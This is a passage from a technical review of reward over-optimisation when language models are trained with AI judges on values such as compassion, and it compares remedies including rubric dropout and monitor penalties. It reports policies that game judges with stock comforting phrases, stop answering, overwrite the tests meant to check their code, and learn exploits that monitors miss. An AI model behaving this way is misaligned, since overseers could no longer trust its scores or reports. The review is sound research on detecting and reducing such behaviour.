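| Picks the expected action | One that always picks the second option, if that is usually the expected one |
| Keeps its choice when the options swap places | One that always picks the more drastic action |
| Does not side with both narrators of a conflict | One that always blames the narrator |
| Finds the moral of a fable | One that remembers the fable from its training text |

No strategy in the table passes every test, so the tests are much more informative together. In a tournament study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, order effects halved but accuracy on fables fell. They warn that checking consistency alone would have missed this drop.

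The results also need a baseline. A policy that clears both narrators may be right if neither did anything wrong, so an increase during training is more informative than the rate itself. Detecting small changes requires many questions. The drop on fables was 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), and the estimate is this precise because both models answered the same 709 questions. With two separate sets of 200 questions, chance alone would often produce a difference of 5 points.

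The main drawback of tests with two labelled options is that most users do not ask moral questions in that form. A model could keep choosing well in these tests while its open-ended advice became evasive or full of stock phrases.

### Statistics from the training run

The cheapest evidence comes from answers that the policy has already written during training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' estimates of how strongly the reward favoured each feature came from a *feature-reward regression*. For all the answers to one prompt, they fitted

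advantage = constant + slope × feature

where the feature might be the number of times "must" appears, in standard deviations. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents easy and hard prompts from distorting the slope.

Half of the features that changed consistently across the three training runs had a clear link to the reward, and 82% of those had moved in the rewarded direction. The regression therefore gives a useful warning, but it would have missed many of the changes. It also does not show whether the judge rewards a feature for its own sake or because better answers contain it. Developers could investigate this by running the same regression on a gold judge's scores. A feature with a high slope for the training judge's scores and none for the gold judge's is a likely source of bias.

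Developers can also track simple measures such as answer length, the share of answers that contain a given phrase, and how similar the answers to unrelated prompts have become. Yang and colleagues saw their policy's answers grow less varied and more like a template late in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a less obvious statistic, the *self-internalization gap*. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

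gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. In each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it gave no useful signal of when to stop training.

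A developer could put a single moral criterion in the prompt in the same way. The method would depend on how well the policy itself understands the criterion, and it could not detect the loss of a value that the criterion leaves out. The published tests cover only medicine and science.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested several diagnostics on a training run that rewarded only style, not correctness. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. They prompted the model to end with a line giving its yes-or-no answer.

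| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model stopped answering most questions. Its accuracy on those it did answer rose, but it answered only about 35, too few to show that it had kept its legal ability.

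The cause is partly uncertain. The software cut off every response at 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until the final line no longer fitted. The model might also have learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would settle the question. Both explanations involve the same flaw in the reward, which did not penalise a missing answer.

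They also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but it was a poor warning sign. The published percentages imply that it fell only from an average of 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, while accuracy collapsed. The change was small because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero. Counting answer lines would have exposed the problem.

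The rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward stayed near zero. This correctly indicated that higher proxy rewards were unrelated to better answers, but it did not clearly show when the failure happened.

Another diagnostic, the Regret Gap, is the gain in proxy reward minus a constant times the gain in true reward. Sahoo and Shenk set the constant using the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards still move together then. The gap rose and ended at about 1.1. However, accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, so the period used to set the constant included part of the collapse.

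A score for lawyerly style rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The score depended almost entirely on length, so it saturated along with the reward and provided little information. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share features with the reward it monitors.

Their citation check failed for a different reason. It tested only whether citations had a plausible form, and all 12 case names it found in one set of answers passed. Five of the 12 were *Boxx v. Long*, so counting repeated strings would have revealed more.

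The equivalent count for moral advice is the share of answers that recommend something. A judge that scores only the quality of the reasoning may not penalise an answer that recommends nothing, but the humanity-only model's refusal to choose between immortality and power would lower this share.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers show people pairs of answers without revealing which model wrote them, and ask which better meets the stated criterion. The judge compares the same pairs in both orders. The researchers then measure how often the judge agrees with people, how often its verdict changes with the order, and how often people agree with one another.

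The small tournament judge's 78.5% agreement with people excludes the 33.5% of pairs it left unresolved. Disagreement among people also limits how closely any judge can match them. On a set of arguments rated by three experts, the larger judge's rank correlation with each expert was 0.45 to 0.47, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another.

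Despite such results, the judge may still be unreliable on the trained policy's text, because training makes the policy produce more of the rare answers that the judge overrates.

The rubric experiments fit this pattern. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria when grading the untrained model's medical answers. The panel rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly credited at the start of training, and 65% by the end. The 10.3% figure has a different denominator, so it is not directly comparable with the other two, but developers could have inferred little about the later rejection rates from it.

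The reasons behind a judge's verdicts can also change. On human-written arguments, the small tournament judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric, which suggested that polished language might influence it. But on the policy's own arguments, the overall verdict agreed with the rhetoric verdict least often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn what drives the judge's verdicts during training only from the policy's own answers. Their judge also changed along with the policy, and after training it left 47.3% of the human-written pairs unresolved.

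Developers should therefore repeat the human comparison at several checkpoints, using the policy's latest answers and including many of its highest-scoring ones. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the rate of agreement is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but not a slight decline.

### A gold reward for contested values

People may disagree about what is compassionate or good for humanity, so an average human rating is not always a satisfactory gold reward. It is often better to keep the disagreement in the data. In the earlier example, two groups rated the same run, and both agreed that the policy got worse beyond a KL divergence of 106. A developer can therefore call the policy over-optimised beyond that point without deciding which group is right.

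Human disagreement can also be used to test the judge, whose verdicts should be least stable where people are most divided. In the tournament study, the larger judge's verdict depended on the order of the pair in 16.6% of cases where people were nearly evenly split and 2.6% where they had a strong preference. The smaller judge's rates were 35.1% and 22.7%, so its inconsistency was a much weaker indicator of disagreement among people.

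Moral theories are another partial substitute. If a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would all reject some advice, a high score for it is suspicious whichever theory is correct. This check may cover many cases, since An and Du's labels for the three theories agreed on 509 of 680 ambiguous dilemmas. But one language model produced all the labels, and its moral biases may explain some of the agreement. Philosophers would need to check the labels before anyone relied on them.

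Cases with wide consensus are the easiest to use. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their policy on 587 low-ambiguity dilemmas from the benchmark by Scherrer and colleagues. A sensible policy should have no trouble with these, so a fall in accuracy is a clear sign of damage. A stable score is only mildly reassuring, because a policy's advice on hard cases may deteriorate while it still handles the easy ones well.

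None of these substitutes measures the contested value itself. They can show that a policy has become worse by almost anyone's standards, which is a narrower finding than showing that it has moved away from what is truly good for humanity. Where two reasonable measures disagree, as the two measures of harm did in the humanity-only run, developers should publish both.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a policy on compassion and saves it every 100 steps. In these invented results, both judges score each saved version from 0 to 100 on a fixed set of questions kept out of training.

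| Measure | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's compassion score | 52 | 63 | 72 | 81 | 88 |
| Gold judge's compassion score | 45 | 55 | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| Proxy-gold gap | 7 | 8 | 12 | 23 | 36 |
| Training judge's score after a plain rewrite | 50 | 60 | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| Answers that recommend something | 92% | 91% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Correct on dilemmas with wide consensus | 84% | 85% | 83% | 77% | 70% |
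| Choices that change with the order of options | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Answers that contain "your feelings are valid" | 4% | 9% | 21% | 48% | 75% |

Up to step 100, the policy seems to be improving. The two judges' scores rise by similar amounts, most of the gain remains after the plain rewrite, and the policy still gives recommendations.

Between steps 100 and 200, the gold judge's score rises by another 5 points, but the share of answers that include a recommendation falls by 13 percentage points. The policy is probably still becoming more compassionate while it becomes less useful. This suggests that the criterion is too narrow and that a better judge of compassion would not solve the problem.

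After step 200, the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. Part of the explanation is wording, which adds 7 points to the training judge's score over the plain rewrite at step 200 (72 − 65) and 27 points at step 400 (88 − 61). Over the same period, the stock phrase spreads and accuracy falls even on the easy dilemmas. The policy is now exploiting the training judge's bias towards comforting language.

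The score on the order test improves at every checkpoint. A developer who relied on it would keep the policy from step 400, which does worst on most of the other measures. Step 200 is the best choice if only compassion matters, and step 100 is safer if users also need advice.

The gold judge could still be wrong, so the developer asks human raters to compare 100 pairs of answers from steps 200 and 400. The raters find the earlier answer more compassionate in 66 pairs (95% interval about 57 to 75), which supports the diagnosis. If they had clearly preferred the later answers, the developer would have had to suspect the gold judge instead, perhaps of marking down comfort that people value.

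## What reduces over-optimisation, and at what cost

When a policy begins to exploit its judge, a developer can rewrite the criterion, soften the labels, improve the judge, restrain the optimiser, or drop the judge and teach the value through documents. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on a policy trained for a single moral value, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, science and coding.

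### Changing the criterion

The easiest remedy is to reword the criterion. When Bai and colleagues saw their over-trained models lecture people, they rewrote some of their principles to steer the judge away from harsh or accusatory answers. Rewording only helps with faults that developers have already noticed, and it can create new ones. A judge that scores harsh answers lower may score soothing phrases higher, and the same models also overused those phrases.

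Randomly choosing one of several wordings for each comparison makes the labels less dependent on any single wording. If one of nine wordings leads the judge to favour answers with disclaimers by 18 percentage points and the other eight do not, the average bias is 2 points. But averaging does not correct a fault that all the wordings share. All nine questions that Kundu and colleagues used left out usefulness, for example, so random sampling could not add it as a criterion.

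Adding a second value directly addresses what a single criterion leaves out. In the gambling-debts example, the plain advice, answer B, ranks third on the judge's compassion scores. The table adds a usefulness score, which is assumed to be accurate.

| Answer | Judge's compassion score | Usefulness | Sum | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Comfort, no view on the loan | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
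| B. Plain advice | 5 | 9 | 14 | +3 |
| C. Understanding, no next step | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| D. Blunt refusal | 2 | 6 | 8 | −3 |

Training now favours B, even though the compassion judge is as biased as before. B comes first only if a point of usefulness is weighted at more than 0.57 of a point of compassion. Favouring B also gives up a little compassion, because C is slightly more compassionate. The best real evidence for this remedy is the humanity run with helpfulness data, in which the model did not become evasive. That run required a large set of human comparisons, which have biases of their own.

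Anthropic has since moved to a much broader statement of values, the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules but generally prefers good judgement to narrow rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but objects mainly that they cannot cover every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also expects training on a narrow behaviour to affect a model's wider character. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does not serve the person. A model trained on such a rule might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

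The humanity-only policy learned to refer people to counsellors without a rule telling it to, so a broad criterion can still produce this behaviour. A long document that explains many values leaves out less than a single sentence does. But the model still has to interpret the document, and developers will find it harder to tell when the model has departed from it.

### Softer labels

In constitutional AI, the preference model learns from the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives one answer a probability p of being better, the preference model learns to separate the two scores by about log(p/(1 − p)). A win-or-lose label treats p as 100%, so training keeps widening the gap even when the judge's decision was close.

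Bai and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it usually settled on one answer and gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. They therefore *clamped* these probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range.

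| Judge's probability | Score gap without clamping | Probability after clamping | Score gap after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 60% | 0.41 |

Clamping reduces the reward gap required by the 99% label from 4.60 to 0.41, which is from 23 times the gap required by the 55% label to only twice that gap. With the KL penalty's weight β set to 1, a gap of 4.60 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better answer by 99, and a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by 1.5.

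Clamping weakens a biased preference but does not reverse it. If the judge favours a comforting phrase in every pair, the preference model still learns to reward the phrase, and a long enough training run can still exploit that bias. Clamping also discards information, because a clearly dangerous answer and a slightly tactless one can now lose by the same margin. It helps little in group-relative training that divides by the spread of the scores, because the division magnifies small gaps again.

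### A stronger judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) compared two training judges. On medical questions, the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, matched the majority verdict of a panel of leading models on 83% of criteria. The stronger judge, an open model with 120 billion parameters, matched it on 92%. During training, the weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one. The policy trained with the stronger judge scored 0.316 on HealthBench at the end of the run and was still improving, while the policy trained with the weaker judge had peaked at 0.293.

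The stronger judge also reduced the drop in overall quality, which the panel rated on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric. The drop shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the panel preferred the trained policy to the starting model on only 37.6% of prompts.

The stronger judge costs substantially more to run, and it has to score every answer during training. It also made the same kinds of mistake as the weaker judge, in nearly the same proportions. Using a larger policy did not help either, since policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in much the same way as one with 7 billion.

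### Do more criteria help?

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as which answer is more compassionate, with several narrower ones that a judge can answer more reliably. It can also include values that a single criterion leaves out. But the policy can learn to satisfy the wording of each item without meeting its intent.

The May 2026 study suggests that the kind of criterion matters more than the number, though it did not compare short rubrics with long ones and so cannot show whether more criteria help. The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that reward including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that check for errors or unwanted content. The answers also became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers have not tested whether a different balance of criteria would prevent the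 decline.

A long rubric does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used averaged about 30 criteria, and the gold reward still peaked and then fell. A developer who expands "be compassionate" into "acknowledges the person's feelings", "names everyone affected" and "offers support" may get answers that do all three in stock phrases. Criteria that rule out faults, such as "does not avoid the question", would be harder to satisfy by adding text, but they are also harder to write because nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong.

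### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. Their method, *rubric dropout*, leaves part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step.

1. The policy writes a group of 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The software randomly removes a fraction of the criteria, but always keeps at least three.
3. It scores all 16 answers on the criteria that remain.
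4. GRPO updates the policy as usual.
5. At the next step, the software makes a new random selection.

All the answers in a group have to be scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, one might score higher than the others only because the software had removed the criterion it failed. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which already scores every criterion in a single call.

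A numerical example shows why this might discourage shortcuts. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. One answer's lead comes from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being kept, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. An answer that exploits one criterion therefore gets a less consistent reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it caused their results.

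The table gives the average gold reward late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
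| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Removing 60% lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score to 27.7%, below that of the run without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also lowered the score, to 27.0%.

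Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were close, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. A developer who can tell when to stop training would therefore gain little from dropout, which is more useful to someone who might train for too long.

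Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is no better than training without dropout. The large gains in science are harder to attribute to chance, although each comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a policy can still earn reward from one copy when the other is removed. If two criteria require the same thing and each is independently removed 50% of the time, both are missing only 25% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and removes them together, so both are missing 50% of the time. It raised the gold reward by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the published comparisons. The largest gain is measured against the weaker of two 4-billion-parameter runs without block dropout, and the stronger of those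 two beat both block dropout runs.

Applying dropout to a single criterion requires first breaking it into parts. Randomly removing parts could be risky if one of them is a safeguard, such as not encouraging self-harm. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such safeguards but have not tested this. Dropout also cannot add a value that is missing from the full rubric.

### Repairing the rubric before training

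Developers can also look for loopholes before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with several language models, using a repeated cycle of attack and repair.

1. An attacker writes a bad answer designed to meet every criterion.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model checks that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
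4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location.

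Across nine test sets, repair raised the rubrics' average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a complete bad answer, accuracy reached just 71.7%.

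Training on the repaired rubrics also produced better policies, with the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three models. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, a model with 3 billion parameters won 24.3% of comparisons after training on repaired rubrics and 18.2% after training on unrepaired ones. The study does not track proxy and gold rewards during training, so it gives only indirect evidence that repair reduces over-optimisation. The method requires many model calls for each prompt.

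For a moral criterion, repair could address both faults. An attacker might submit answer A from the gambling example, which offers comfort but no advice. The checking model could flag the missing advice and prompt a new criterion if it assesses overall quality, but it may flag nothing if it assesses only compassion.

Generated rubrics are especially unreliable when the honest response is that no firm conclusion is possible, as with some moral dilemmas. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested them on factual questions of this kind. One question asked for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied evidence included no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for 0.0%. An answer that gave this figure scored 100, and an honest answer that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

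An attacker exploited the rubrics of 11 language models on 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks. On 45 harder tasks, the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time, while rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed never failed. Reliable rubrics are therefore possible, but someone has to work out the right answer first. The measured rates also depend on the model that checks the attacks. With the same rubrics and answers, Qin and colleagues got failure rates of 33%, 76% and 67% from three versions of the checker. Rubric repair also uses a model to check attacks, so that model's mistakes can end up in the revised rubric.

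### Limiting the optimiser

With early stopping, the developer leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the saved version of the policy with the highest gold reward. This requires regular testing and gives up any genuine improvement that later training might have brought. Early stopping works well when the judge mismeasures the value and the gold reward has a clear peak.

Training may harm an omitted value from the start. In the gambling example, even light training lowered usefulness, and the humanity-only policy was already evading a harmless question at the point where it performed best overall. When to stop training therefore depends on how much the developer cares about the omitted value.

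In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. It can also fail completely if the policy finds an exploit close to the starting model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a KL penalty in all its experiments, but on the hardest coding problems all ten unmonitored policies still learned to overwrite the tests meant to check their code. Penalties on single features such as length are weaker still, because a penalty set relative to the other answers in the group lets them all grow longer together.

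### Penalties from a monitor

Wong and colleagues added a monitor that checks each answer for signs of reward hacking and lowers the answer's reward if it finds any. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity.

Their coding task shows how a penalty changes the incentives. The policy got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. It solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, and overwriting the tests earned 3.5. Suppose a monitor deducts 3 points and is right 90% of the time:

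overwriting the tests = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt = 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts now earn more reward than cheating, and the margin grows when the problems are easier. If the policy could solve 60% of them, an honest attempt would earn 2.0 points. In the experiments without a monitor, all runs learned to cheat on the hard problems, compared with 60% on an easier set.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and policies often learned to produce exploits that the monitor missed. Most runs with simple penalties from real monitors still ended in reward hacking.

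Wong and colleagues got better results by using a more capable judge, flagging answers more readily and training on easier problems. When they used a probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task where policies learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, the improved judge cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points with no loss of performance. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge cut the hallucination rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

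These tasks had known loopholes that the researchers could measure. For a policy trained on compassion, the monitor would be a second judge of the same contested value. It could catch an omission only if its instructions covered that value, for example with a rule to flag answers that avoid giving advice.

### Teaching compassion through documents

A model can also learn a value without optimising against a judge. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a model compassion for animals this way. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant. For this stage, they generated about 3,000 documents, including memos, research abstracts and news stories, that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. Many also stated that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy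 for non-human beings.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to predict the next word in these documents. A second copy was instruction-tuned on compassionate answers to questions about animals. Neither copy was trained to raise a judge's score. Both then received ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. The table gives their scores on ANIMA, a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

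| Further unrelated training | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large initial advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of format, because the document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other model on 0.19 million. The other model's ANIMA score rose by 11 points during training that did not mention animals, so ANIMA probably measures general question-answering skill as well as compassion.

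In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction tuning greatly reduced the compassion score, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. Seawell and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning did more damage than imitation. Nobody yet knows which kinds of later training preserve a value learned this way.

The documents have a less obvious drawback. The prompt used to write them asked for authoritative text with "realistic statistics", and the resulting studies and figures were invented. According to one memo, a park in Singapore reduced the displacement of urban foxes by 65%. The trained model did no worse on tests of power-seeking, resistance to misuse and common-sense reasoning, but none of these tests would show whether it had learned to treat the false findings as true. A developer could avoid this problem by using real research or clearly fictional stories.

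### Compassion or compassionate wording?

The ANIMA test cannot reliably distinguish compassion from compassionate wording. It has 26 questions, and a Gemini model marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 standards, such as whether the answer offers less harmful alternatives. The test does favour substance in some ways. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly, and control questions check that it doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly cannot feel.

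But some standards depend heavily on wording. In a published example, the judge assessed whether an answer about the feelings of bivalves, such as mussels, showed humility about the evidence. It checked for approved phrases, including "we cannot be entirely certain". The judge noted that the answer did not explicitly acknowledge uncertainty, but passed it partly because it contained "best available information suggests". A model could learn to write such phrases without giving animals any more weight in its advice.

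The Gemini model used as the judge also wrote the training documents. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same templates with other models, scores were lower, at 38.4% with documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok 4 Fast, compared with 46.7% with Gemini. They attribute the difference to the quality of the data, but the judge may also give higher scores to a style like its own. They have not yet checked its scores against human ratings.

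A control model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8% on ANIMA, compared with 55.7% for the animal-welfare model. Training on more documents, whatever their subject, therefore cannot explain the whole gain. But the control documents did not teach the vocabulary of animal welfare, so the comparison does not show whether the animal-welfare model learned the value or only its wording.

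A test of actions would be more convincing. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) scores what an AI agent buys for a customer. In one scenario, the customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the seven options include a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The request does not mention animal welfare, and the bullfight is the closest match by design. The agent gets no credit for expressing concern about animals if it books the bullfight anyway. A model could still pass by avoiding every listing that mentions animals, so the test would also need some harmless animal attractions.

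### The remedies compared

Few of the methods below have been tried on a single moral value, so most of the entries are inferences from how each method works and from results in other areas.

| Remedy | Does it help with a mismeasured value? | Does it help with an omitted value? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the criterion | Yes, for faults already noticed | Only if the new wording names it | New labels; possible new biases |
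| Sample several wordings | Yes, for biases specific to one wording | No, unless some wordings name it | Very little |
| Add a second value | Sometimes, by outweighing the bias | Yes, for the value added | More data and a choice of weights |
| Soft labels and clamping | Weakens the bias but does not reverse it | No | Less information about serious differences |
| Stronger judge | Yes, but not completely | No | More expensive scoring throughout training |
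| Rubric | Yes, if the items are precise | Yes, for the values it lists | Writing and checking; padded answers |
| Rubric dropout | Slows exploitation | No | Very little once a rubric exists |
| Rubric repair | Yes, where vague criteria cause the error | Sometimes, if the checker considers overall quality | Many model calls before training |
| Early stopping | Yes, if a gold reward shows the peak | Only limits the loss | Regular testing; later gains given up |
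| KL limit | Sometimes | Only limits the loss | Slower progress towards the value |
| Monitor penalty | Yes, for exploits the monitor recognises | Only if the monitor checks for it | Extra scoring and false alarms |
| Training on documents | Avoids the judge during training | Not directly | Effect may fade; false documents may mislead the model |
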